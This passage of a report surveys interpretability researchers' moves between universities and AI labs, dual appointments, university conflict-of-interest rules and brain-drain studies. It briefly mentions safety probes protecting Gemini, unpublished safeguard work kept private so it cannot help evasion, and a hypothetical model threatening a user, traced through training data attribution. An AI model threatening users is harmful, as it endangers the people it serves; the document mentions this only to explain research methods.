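Engels was the second of seven authors on the January 2026 Gemini probes paper. Kramár and colleagues credit Kantamneni's study with introducing the single-head attention probe, and they developed the probe they selected as their best from that design. The students had tried the attention probe only after the two-week sprint, while expanding their results into a full paper. About a year after they published that paper, the idea had contributed to research that Google used to protect Gemini.

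Engels has since turned to post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. He also stress-tests alignment methods, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. The research updates listed under *Josh Engels* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, include evidence that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers. An outsider would have found this very hard to study, because it requires access to Gemini's training.

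Engels has been productive at DeepMind, but he was also productive at MIT. Nobody knows what he would have done with the rest of his doctorate, including whether he would have developed his own research agenda. His record since the move shows that leaving early can work for a student who already has a strong publication record and knows his future manager. It is weaker evidence that leaving would work for a first-year doctoral student who has neither.

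### Samuel Marks and the route to OpenAI

Samuel Marks moved later in his career. He took part in MATS in summer 2022 while he was a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard. After finishing his doctorate in May 2023, he became a postdoc in David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University. He wrote on his web page that he hoped understanding AI systems would "somehow help" with aligning them to human values.

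Sam Marks later joined Anthropic, almost certainly after the company published its April 2024 notes, which discussed his paper on circuits in a section about research by other groups. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which, according to the MATS page *Sam Marks*, works on honesty, auditing models for alignment problems and improving oversight.

Marks's postdoc was temporary, so he would soon have had to find another job even if he had wanted to stay at a university, whereas Engels could have stayed at MIT for several more years. For people in Marks's position, the alternatives to a lab are a faculty post, which may not be available, or another temporary contract. Someone who has to move anyway doesn't need a very strong reason to join a lab.

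Similar moves to OpenAI are harder to identify. Dan Mossing, who leads its interpretability team, came from neuroscience. His colleague Tom Dupré la Tour was a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, from 2015 to 2022, according to his MATS profile. Either man may have worked at a university during those years, but neither profile mentions an interpretability group like Bau's or Tegmark's. Most of the evidence about leaving such groups for a lab comes from Anthropic and DeepMind.

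### Internships and student-researcher posts

Doctoral students who don't want to leave their university can work at a lab temporarily. In June 2026 Timo Kaufmann, a doctoral student at LMU Munich, began six months as a student researcher at DeepMind in London. LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) reports that he joined the Amplified Oversight team, which studies how people can supervise increasingly capable models. His post isn't in interpretability, but it shows how a student can work on a company team for a fixed period while staying in a university group.

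A temporary post can also become permanent, as it did for Trenton Bricken. He started a doctorate in Gabriel Kreiman's lab at Harvard in 2021, studying links between neuroscience and machine learning. According to his CV, he then visited a theoretical neuroscience centre at Berkeley for about four months and joined Anthropic as a resident in January 2023. There he used sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, to separate features in superposition. He co-authored the April 2024 notes on how Anthropic had improved its SAE training. The team considered a change to the penalty on activity the most important improvement.

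Bricken paused his doctorate to stay at Anthropic, and for some time he expected the pause to last. According to MATS's *Trenton Bricken*, he now has the degree, with a thesis on sparse representations in biological and artificial neural networks, a subject close to his work at Anthropic. Nanda points out that students can often take a year's leave of absence, and Bricken's case shows that even a longer break need not end a doctorate.

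The harder questions are who supervises the student, who owns the results and who decides whether to publish them. A student on a company team has both a university adviser, who wants a thesis, and a company manager, who may want a method that works on a private model. LMU's announcement covers the length of Kaufmann's post and the team, but not ownership or publication. Students should agree on both in writing before they start, because examiners can't assess a thesis chapter that a company won't release.

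Even safety research can go unpublished. Shah and Farquhar say their team has not published most of its work on developing safeguards against severe risks. That may be sensible, since a detailed account of a safeguard could help people evade it, but a doctoral student who had spent six months on such work might have little published work to show for it.

Gurnee's and Engels's projects with Nanda avoided much of this difficulty. They used open models, so the papers didn't have to reveal anything about a company's private systems, and senior researchers from MIT were co-authors. For a student who mainly wants a lab researcher's advice and a publishable paper, MATS may be a better choice than a lab internship. An internship makes more sense for someone who wants to work on private models or in a company's codebase.

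### What a doctorate still offers

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he knew many people who had been very miserable during their doctorates, and that he had heard of supervisors who delayed students' graduation to keep them working. But he also knew people who had loved their doctorates and didn't want to leave. He advises anyone considering a university group or a company team to ask its current members, in private, how much time the supervisor gives them and what they would change. He advises against joining a famous supervisor whose students are unhappy.

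His main concession is that a doctorate is often better preparation for setting a new research agenda, and the field still needs people who can do that. Some researchers he respects recommend a doctorate for this reason. They think that having to find a direction with little guidance is one of the best ways to become good at it.

Labs often need researchers to work on the team's projects rather than their own. Anthropic tells applicants in its job advertisement that it works as one team on a few large projects and prefers these to "smaller and more specific puzzles". When DeepMind set up its applied interpretability team under Arthur Conmy, it expected recruits to have much less autonomy than a typical doctoral student and to spend about half their time implementing existing methods. A team that wants to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people probably has to work this way.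 Gurnee's thesis, which includes a chapter on the equations that describe changing systems, would have been harder to write on such a team.

Nanda says that DeepMind's safety team can choose its own work and start preparing for a problem it expects to matter in six or twelve months. That is a lot of freedom for a company team, but a doctoral student can spend several years on an idea that nobody else believes in. A lab team also tends to change direction together. After mostly negative results, DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from SAEs. They may well have been right, but if SAEs turn out to be more useful than they thought, someone outside the team is more likely to discover it.

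Students who want to make a known method work in a deployed model gain a great deal from joining a lab and may gain little from two more years at a university. They give up more by leaving if they want to invent a different kind of method, particularly if they have a good adviser and the work doesn't need a frontier model.

### The other people labs hire

University interpretability groups have never been the labs' only source of staff. In 2023 Chris Olah said most members of Anthropic's interpretability team had come from careers in other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience and software engineering. One example is Josh Batson, who leads the team's work on circuits. The host of his Stanford talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* introduced him as a pure mathematician by training who had worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical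 research institute.

This is partly because the field is young. Very few people had doctorates in interpretability in 2023, so a growing team had to hire people without one. Anthropic still accepts a strong research record in any field, but its advertisement also asks for some work on interpretability, which applicants can do in a programme such as MATS or in their own time. The base salary is $315,000 to $560,000, so pay probably attracts people living on a doctoral stipend, as well as access to models.

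DeepMind also recruits broadly. In February 2025 its safety team planned to focus its first hiring round that year on engineers, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that they aren't looking for any one type of person, and they now treat engineer and scientist as versions of the same job. An interpretability doctorate is one good way to prepare for work at a lab, but a student whose only aim is to work at a lab doesn't need to start a doctorate.

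Researchers can also affect a lab's models without joining it. Nanda thinks outsiders should aim to produce evidence strong enough for a lab's safety team to take up their method and test it further. He recommends considering side effects and costs from the start, and talking to lab staff during the research instead of after it. Recent recruits are often better contacts than team leaders because they have more time. He praised METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for keeping up such conversations.

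DeepMind's safety team advised more than 70 outside projects in the two years to July 2026. Under this kind of arrangement, a university researcher can develop a method on open models and leave the private tests and the changes to production code to people at the lab. The attention probe reached DeepMind's research on Gemini in much the same way, although one of the students who had introduced it was working at DeepMind by then.

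## The case for university posts, held alone or alongside a lab job

Some interpretability researchers have left companies for universities, and others work for both at once. Supporters of university posts argue that professors can choose unfashionable subjects, work with people from other departments and train students. A second job at a lab can give them what universities lack, including large models, engineers and early knowledge of what the company is building.

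Staying outside the labs puts researchers at a disadvantage. Frazier (2026), writing with Bharat Chandar in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, points out that lab researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. They report that at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Neither of them studies interpretability, but their reason for staying at a university applies to it. They fear that if professors and students keep leaving, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A lab's account of what happens inside its own models is hard to check unless some people who understand the methods work elsewhere.

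### Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg

Fernanda Viégas trained in design and has a doctorate from the MIT Media Lab. Martin Wattenberg has a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. They have worked together since 2003, at first on data visualisation. They led a visualisation lab at IBM, founded their own studio and then joined Google, where they set up People + AI Research (PAIR), a team that studies how to design AI around the people who use it.

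Wattenberg became a professor of computer science at Harvard in autumn 2021, and Viégas followed in spring 2022. In Harvard SEAS's announcement, *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, Viégas said her main reason was to collaborate with people in health care, government, biology and law. She said Harvard opened up possibilities "that don't exist in industry", and she also hoped to return to art. A meteorologist with 25 years' experience told the pair that one of their best-known works, an animated map of winds across the United States, had helped him understand differences in wind patterns he looked at every day.

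Wattenberg talked more about curiosity. He said that even when a new deep learning system works well, how it works is still largely a mystery. He called this a basic scientific problem that was appealing in itself and might reveal something about the human mind. This is close to the traditional case for a university post, that a question can be worth several years' work even if the answer doesn't help a product.

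Both were speaking in their new employer's announcement, an unlikely place to criticize the old one or discuss pay. They were also senior, with long records of well-known work, and Harvard gave each a named chair. A lab researcher a few years out of a doctorate would probably have to start as an assistant professor, with less security and less choice of university.

They kept their ties with Google, planning to give up the day-to-day management of PAIR but continue advising on its strategy. Wattenberg also hoped Harvard and Google would collaborate. More than four years later, both still had roles at the company. In February 2026 Wattenberg's profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, listed him as a part-time member of PAIR and placed the team in Google DeepMind. In July MIT's *Martin Wattenberg* listed him as a Principal Scientist at Google. In September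 *Fernanda Viégas*, a profile from Harvard's Kempner Institute, another research centre, listed her under the same title. The title alone could suggest a full-time job, but Wattenberg's February profile described his role as part-time. Viégas's profile doesn't mention her hours.

### What they have worked on at Harvard

Viégas and Wattenberg lead Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab. One of its best-known projects began in 2023, when Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what to wear to a fancy work event. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her using masculine grammatical forms. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman.

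The mistake would not have shown in English, because an English speaker can give advice about clothes without revealing whether they think they are talking to a man or a woman. The lab later built a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user, including age, gender and class. Most interpretability tools are for experts, but Viégas wants to use advances in interpretability to give ordinary users more control over AI systems.

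The dashboard combines the pair's old interest in visualisation with their newer interest in interpretability. They might have built something similar at Google, since PAIR also designs AI for ordinary users. But a company may be reluctant to show customers that its chatbot has guessed their social class, whereas a university group doesn't have to worry about losing customers.

In 2025 Wattenberg and nine colleagues also published a more technical paper, on the weaknesses of SAEs in large vision models, which process images. A summary on *Martin Wattenberg*, his page at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes ordinary SAEs as highly unstable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat features as facts about the model, because if two SAE training runs produce different features, at least some of the differences come from the SAEs.

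Their remedy restricts the patterns that an SAE can learn. An ordinary SAE can choose almost any pattern that helps it rebuild the model's activity. In an archetypal SAE, each pattern, d, has to be a weighted average of real records of activity, x₁ to xₙ:

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose there are only two records, (2, 0) and (0, 4). Equal weights of ½ give the pattern (1, 2), halfway between them. No choice of weights can give (5, 5), so the SAE can't learn a pattern that far from anything the model has produced. The paper reports that this rule makes the features much more stable. SAEs that use a relaxed version of the rule rebuild the activity as well as the best existing SAEs and learn more structured features.

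ML Anthology's *Wattenberg, Martin* lists two more of his recent papers, one on how language models form representations from the examples in a prompt and another on the concepts inside a vision model called DINO. Seven of the SAE paper's ten authors, including Wattenberg, also worked on the DINO paper, which suggests a lasting collaboration. It is harder to tell how much of this depended on his leaving Google. The papers show he has had time for basic questions at Harvard, but not that Google would have stopped him from asking them.

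### Telling a move from an internship

Many professors have worked at a technology company at some point, so moves from labs to universities are easy to overcount. A student who spends a summer at Google and becomes a professor six years later hasn't left a lab for a faculty post in any useful sense.

Mor Geva moved from a lab to a university. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mor Geva* records that she took her doctorate there, was a postdoc at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, and is now an assistant professor at Tel Aviv, where she studies the inner workings of large language models. Like Samuel Marks when he left Northeastern for Anthropic, she would have needed another job soon anyway. Their careers show that researchers finishing a postdoc can move in either direction between universities and labs.

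In December 2025 Geva was also a visiting researcher at Google Research, a different part of the company from Google DeepMind. A visiting position is a looser connection than a dual appointment. Her Google Research page, *Mor Geva*, lists publications including Patchscopes, a framework for using a language model to explain its own internal representations in ordinary language. She and her colleagues wanted to understand models' behaviour, check that it matched human values and correct it before anything went wrong.

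Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, by contrast, came to their professorships from research posts outside the frontier labs. Saphra worked at New York University, Google and Facebook earlier in her career, according to Boston University's *Naomi Saphra*. She joined Boston University's faculty in July 2026 from a three-year research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Wiegreffe interned on a medical research team at Google in 2019, while a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. She finished her doctorate in 2022, became a postdoc at Ai2 and started as an assistant professor at the University of Maryland in 2025.

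Viégas, Wattenberg and Geva are the clear cases here of researchers who worked at Google or Google DeepMind and then joined a faculty. Three cases are too few to show how common such moves are, especially since all three people had worked for the same parent company. Others may have made the same move from Anthropic or OpenAI, or without announcing it.

There is some reason to expect that few academics who join AI labs will return to universities. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an ideal cycle in which academics go into industry, learn things they could not have learned at a university and return to teach them. But he expects most colleagues who have taken leave to work at AI labs to stay there. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, quotes him on the difficulty of giving up a company's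 computing power to work with students who have very little. This is one professor's forecast about AI as a whole, and interpretability may be a partial exception because researchers can do much of it on small open models.

Saphra's career shows what a researcher can gain from working outside the labs. In *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (John, 2026), she says the fellowship gave her "a dizzying level of intellectual freedom in research". She aims to understand completely how language models learn during training, a project with no obvious end date. She also works with natural and social scientists who want to use interpretability to learn what scientific models have discovered about the world, and she has become particularly interested in fish. A team with an 18-month safety plan would probably not hire someone for this work.

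However, Saphra was describing a research fellowship. New professors also have to teach, sit on committees and raise money for their students. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), on companies' recruitment of professors, pointed out that researchers at corporate labs spend less time chasing grants. Professors can in principle choose any subject, but they may be able to pursue only the ones that somebody will fund.

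### Professors who added a lab job

Roger Grosse was an established academic before he joined Anthropic. He has held a Canadian research chair in AI since 2017, according to CIFAR's *Roger Grosse*, and Anthropic was founded several years later. In August 2026, his University of Toronto page listed him as both an associate professor and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team.

At Anthropic, Grosse works on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for something a model does. If a model unexpectedly threatens a user, for example, researchers could look for the training texts that led to the threat. He sees this as a first step towards investigating the detailed mechanisms. Holding both posts makes sense for this subject, because a university group can develop attribution methods on an open model but can't trace Claude's behaviour to its training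 data without access to that data.

A professor can hold two titles without doing both jobs at the same time. In April 2024, the Vector Institute's profile of Roger Grosse listed him as on leave from the Toronto research institute, which he helped found. The institute had removed the note by June 2026, which suggests that he had come back. The leave would have mattered a good deal to a student hoping for his supervision in 2024, but a student who knew only his two titles would have missed it.

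Ellie Pavlick is a harder case because the evidence about her company job conflicts. In April 2024 she was working at both Brown University and Google DeepMind, according to *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, a Quanta Magazine interview about her research. Her own page at Brown, *Ellie Pavlick*, still mentioned the DeepMind job in September 2026, but it was probably out of date, since it also listed her as an assistant professor, a rank she no longer holds. Brown University's page about her, also titled *Ellie Pavlick*, described her in December 2026 as an associate professor and the director of a national research institute on AI assistants, and didn't mention a company. She may have left DeepMind, or Brown may not list outside jobs on that page.

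Pavlick's research is a good example of the breadth that supporters of university posts have in mind. She asks whether language models have concepts. Philosophers and linguists were discussing what it means to have a concept long before such models existed. Her group at Brown often works with researchers from both fields, and with cognitive scientists and neuroscientists. To test whether a model has a concept, she looks for a structure inside it that represents the concept and helps cause the model's behaviour.

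In one study, she and her colleagues found a single vector (a list of numbers) that made a model retrieve capital cities. Adding it while the model processed a question about France produced Paris, and the same vector produced Warsaw for Poland. The model seemed to have learned a general operation for finding capitals rather than memorising each one separately.

Another experiment tested what a model with no visual input had learned about colour. Computers can represent a colour as a code of three numbers, for its red, green and blue content. A model might give the right code for purple only because that code appeared in its training data. Pavlick's team therefore shifted all the codes, so that "yellow", for instance, went with the code for green. Given some of the shifted codes, the model did well at working out the others. It couldn't have memorised them, so it must have used something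 it had learned about how colours relate.

Pavlick expects the most important work of the next ten years to be unglamorous, mainly developing sound methods for finding representations like these. Anthropic's interpretability group now works to a much shorter horizon. But Pavlick was at DeepMind when she said this, so a lab job evidently didn't stop her from thinking that far ahead. She also had a university post where she could pursue such ideas, which may have helped.

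### Rules for two employers

Universities generally let professors work for companies, within limits. Harvard University's *Statement on Outside Activities of Holders of Academic Appointments* (2000) limits outside activities to 20% of a full-time academic's total professional effort, or about one day in a five-day week. Individual faculties can set lower limits. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* allows an average of one working day a week during the academic year.

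Some well-known dual appointments would far exceed these limits. In 2018 Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook and the rest at New York University. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook's AI lab that year, also spent most of his time at the company. A full-time Harvard professor could not do the same without an exception. The obvious alternatives are to take leave, as Grosse did from Toronto, or to hold a part-time university post.

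Harvard restricts the kind of outside work professors do as well as the time they spend on it. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Policies Relating to Research and Other Professional Activities*, last amended in 2017, tells professors to consult a dean before accepting any outside management position. The university considers executive jobs almost always inappropriate if they could seriously distract professors or divide their loyalties. Viégas and Wattenberg's plan to stop managing PAIR day to day fits these rules well, but the announcement doesn't say that Harvard required it, and the general policies don't show what the university agreed with them individually.

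Harvard also expects professors to run the research projects they lead through the university unless a dean approves another arrangement, partly so that students and colleagues can take part. A professor who wanted to lead a large interpretability project entirely inside Google would therefore probably need permission. The arts and sciences faculty is especially wary of work that would normally be done at Harvard but is done elsewhere to the university's disadvantage.

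Students have some protection too. Professors should talk to a dean if they direct students into a research area from which they hope to make money. The faculty reasons that such a professor would find it hard to judge objectively what was best for the student. Suppose a professor with a Google salary has to choose a student's thesis topic, either a new probe that Google could use or a study of how small models learn grammar. The professor may honestly prefer the probe, but the student can't easily tell whether the salary influenced the advice.

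The rule on publication is stricter. Professors may not give an outside organisation the right to censor research if any part of it takes place under Harvard's auspices. If a student did half of a project at Harvard and half on a company's private model, the professor could not let the company veto the paper. A company that disliked this condition could still refuse access to its model. The rule also doesn't cover research done wholly inside a company, where most disputes over unpublished safety work are likely to arise.

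Enforcement relies heavily on professors' honesty. The faculty can impose sanctions for serious violations, but it leaves professors to decide whether a borderline case needs discussion. It admits that this exposes colleagues and the university to substantial risk. A student considering a supervisor with two jobs should ask how many days a week the supervisor spends at the university, who can delay a paper and whether the company has any claim on the results.

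### Divided loyalty

Critics of dual appointments think rules like these can't solve the basic problem. In 2018 Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists criticized Facebook's use of dual appointments in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that the arrangement harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios. By then Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles, though it said it avoided taking too many from any one faculty.

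Another critic, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, thought companies and universities tend to ask different questions. An academic might study how social media changes the way people think, he said, while a social network might want to know whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. An employer could influence an interpretability researcher's questions in the same way. A professor might want to know how a model represents grammar, while a company might pay researchers to find out whether a probe that uses less compute would catch the same attacks.

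Malik disagreed. He told Axios that Facebook's researchers could follow their own interests and publish results that reflected badly on the company. He was still advising students at Berkeley, and he felt he had already "paid my dues to academia". His account is first-hand, but he was describing his own employer, and policies can change. The freedom he described in 2018 may not apply to every lab today, since DeepMind's safety team keeps much of its work on safeguards unpublished.

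*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts any academic who also has a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest, whether or not it affects their judgement. By that definition, Viégas, Wattenberg and Grosse all have one. This doesn't mean they are biased, and nothing in their published careers shows that a company has distorted their university research. They still have good reason to disclose the second job on papers and to prospective students.

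*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) offers better evidence than either side had in 2018. Daniel Yue of Harvard Business School identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper. He used citations to test whether company involvement made their research more influential. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and the others averaged 38, but companies may simply hire researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

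Yue therefore compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year, some with company colleagues and some with university colleagues. Most of the difference disappeared, leaving an increase of 12% to 44%, depending on the statistical method, after adjusting for field. Company involvement also made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

He explains this as a trade-off between resources and constraints. In his model, each possible project has a scientific value, S, and a value to the company, F. A university researcher chooses the project with the highest S. A company researcher chooses the one with the highest F, but company resources multiply its scientific value by R. Suppose project A has S = 10 and F = 4, and project B has S = 8 and F = 9. The university researcher chooses A and produces work with a scientific value of 10. The company researcher chooses B and produces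 work with a scientific value of 8R. If R is 1.5, that is 12, which is more than the university researcher produces, but if R is 1.1, it is only 8.8, which is less.

Yue found that researchers were more likely to work on computer science, engineering and language processing when a company was involved, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. This fits Viégas's reason for going to Harvard, where she hoped to find collaborators in fields including health care and biology.

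It also supports keeping a university post alongside a company one. In 2018 Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill University and Facebook, published with industry colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. That year she also published with university colleagues on adapting cancer treatment in mice and on controlling a smart wheelchair. Her company job evidently allowed research of little use to Facebook. But she had given up teaching entirely, which is a loss if training students is one of the main reasons to hold a university post.

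Yue uses each researcher's university papers to estimate what they would have done without the company. If a job at Google also changed what a professor worked on at the university, perhaps by making language models seem more important than wheelchairs, his comparison would not detect it. Recht's complaint was partly about such effects. Testing for them would require comparing professors' work before and after they took a second job, or comparing it with the work of similar colleagues who never did. The study also covers only papers from before 2017, and most of its researchers had a dual affiliation for just one year, whereas Wattenberg has kept his for much longer.

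Oren Etzioni, who then led Ai2, suggested that professors should split their time equally between the two employers instead of spending 80% at the company. An equal split would leave more time for students, but half of a professor's week is still well over Harvard's limit for full-time staff, and the salary would still give the professor a reason to please the company. Every critic Axios interviewed preferred that companies fund university research directly, through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. Professors would then have only one employer, but they would still depend on a company for money. Interpretability researchers would also lose the access to private models that makes a second job attractive.

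## The case that these moves weaken university research

Critics worry more about researchers who leave universities altogether than about professors who take a second job at a company, because those professors keep their students. They complain that universities lose the professors and senior students who would have taught newcomers, that the researchers who stay increasingly study what the labs find useful, and that people close to the labs get credit for ideas that academics published earlier.

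### Who leaves

The best figures cover AI as a whole. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked researchers who had published scientific papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Employment records show where people work even after they stop publishing. Earlier studies lost track of those people because they relied on the affiliations printed on papers.

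By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academics who leave each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, a university that started with 100 young AI researchers would lose about 29 of them within five years. Roughly 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later. Pay is one obvious reason. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with about $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars.

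Universities also tend to lose the people they would most like to keep. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. That compares two extremes, so it doesn't show what proportion of the best young researchers leave.

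In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested whether publishing a paper makes a researcher more likely to move to industry. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referee reports even for papers it rejects. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

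The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students it appeared only for men, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track post. A supervisor who helps a student publish a good paper may therefore also help a company find that student.

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin came closer to measuring what the remaining students lose, by studying students at universities that AI professors had left. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), they found 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. Graduates of the affected universities who founded AI start-ups then raised less early funding. The effect was largest when a tenured professor had left four to six years before the student graduated, which is about when many doctoral students start. AI Index (2021) reports that doctoral students were affected more than undergraduates. Start-up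 funding is a poor measure of how well someone has learned to do research, but the pattern is what we would expect if students had lost a teacher.

### What happens to their research

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, so both groups had changed jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the university group, and their patents had risen more than sixfold.

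Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop using another method. Five years after moving, researchers at the six companies published about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track posts. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, but treat the number cautiously. People hoping for a company job may publish unusually often beforehand, which would exaggerate the drop, but some might have become even more productive had they stayed.

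Publishing fewer papers does not necessarily mean doing less useful research. The people who moved to the six companies then published more AI papers in the most cited 10%, though fewer such papers in other areas. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) had less encouraging results in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. Of the 60,701 researchers in their sample, 4,751 had moved from a university to industry. Those who moved gained citations at first compared with similar people who stayed, but the gain shrank the longer they were in industry.

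Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors studied the question again in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, using data on 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, according to the literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). They found that researchers' work became less cited, less novel and less disruptive the longer they spent in industry. A disruptive paper is one that later researchers cite in place of the work it built on.

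### Where new doctoral graduates go

The newest figures suggest that universities are doing better than the studies of departures imply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people who had just finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

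Of the 80 additional graduates in 2024, 66 went into academia. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. Engineering professors and department chairs at four American universities gave Fortune conflicting answers about whether high pay was emptying academic labs (*AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages*, 2025).

The figures are good news for universities, but they cover only new graduates. They don't separate professorships from postdocs, and a postdoc may leave for a lab within two years, as Samuel Marks did. They also leave out professors who quit and students who leave before finishing their degrees, such as Josh Engels.

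### Whether interpretability is losing its teachers

All of these numbers are about AI or computer science in general and may not hold for interpretability. The Census data end in 2021, when very few people worked on interpretability. The six companies that Miserocchi and colleagues studied include Google's parent, Alphabet, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Paper counts could also be misleading, because Anthropic has published much of its interpretability research on its own website instead of at conferences.

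The labs have also taken fewer people from university interpretability groups than the term "brain drain" suggests. Most of Anthropic's team in 2023 had come from other fields, so hiring them did not harm those groups, though it may have harmed physics or biology departments.

However, the groups are small, and the known departures are concentrated in a few of them. Engels and Wes Gurnee both worked with Max Tegmark at MIT, and Marks was in David Bau's group at Northeastern. When a fourth-year student leaves a group of eight, the group loses a teacher as well as the student's next few papers, because senior students do much of the day-to-day teaching.

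The best reply to this worry is that universities are hiring new professors. Mor Geva, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Saphra run or are starting groups that study language models, and John reports that MIT has hired Alex Damian from the Kempner Institute. They should have no trouble finding students, since Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was the topic that most excited people about to start a doctorate. But a student who joined Saphra in autumn 2026 would probably not finish until about 2031, whereas a lab that hires a postdoc gets a trained researcher immediately. If students are plentiful and supervisors are scarce, each professor who leaves does more damage than the AI-wide averages suggest.

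Some researchers leave universities for smaller organisations instead of frontier labs. Ching Fang finished a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia in 2024 and became a postdoc at Harvard that October. By November 2025 Fang was a full-time researcher at the start-up Goodfire, using interpretability to find out what scientific models have learned. Saphra works on much the same question at a university. Harvard lost a researcher, as it would have if Fang had joined Anthropic, but the field kept a researcher outside the frontier labs.

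Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu may not have left their university. Their paper with two colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), lists both as affiliated with Stanford and with Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. The contact addresses are Transluce's, which suggests but doesn't prove that they mainly work there.

### Whose questions get studied

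Companies can influence university research without hiring anyone, because they control models and information that researchers need. United Nations University reports that over 90% of notable AI models in 2025 came from industry. The developers of several of the largest, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose basic details such as the size of the training data or how long training took. Academics can't investigate how training produced a behaviour if they don't know how the model was trained.

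Limited computing power also constrains university research. Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a report that describes graduate students scrounging for processors while the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

Companies can also discourage research they dislike. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues take this as a warning that labs may not tolerate work that conflicts with their commercial interests. It is one case, and Gebru's paper wasn't about interpretability. DeepMind's decision not to publish most of its work on safeguards is closer to the subject, though the company has a security reason for it.

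Critics worry more that academics will adopt the companies' priorities even without being pressured to. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites evidence that AI research is concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's influence on AI, told MIT Sloan that if companies set the benchmarks, postdocs are likely to follow them "instead of thinking about things differently".

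Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that whatever Anthropic publishes often becomes a focus for interpretability research. They list 11 follow-ups from 2024 alone to the company's promising 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, several of them by the labs themselves. When sparse autoencoders later disappointed, DeepMind's team could move on to other work far more easily than a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on them.

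But donors, as well as labs, set the agenda. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Those donors care about catastrophic risk, and would presumably have favoured the subject even if no company could sell anything based on it.

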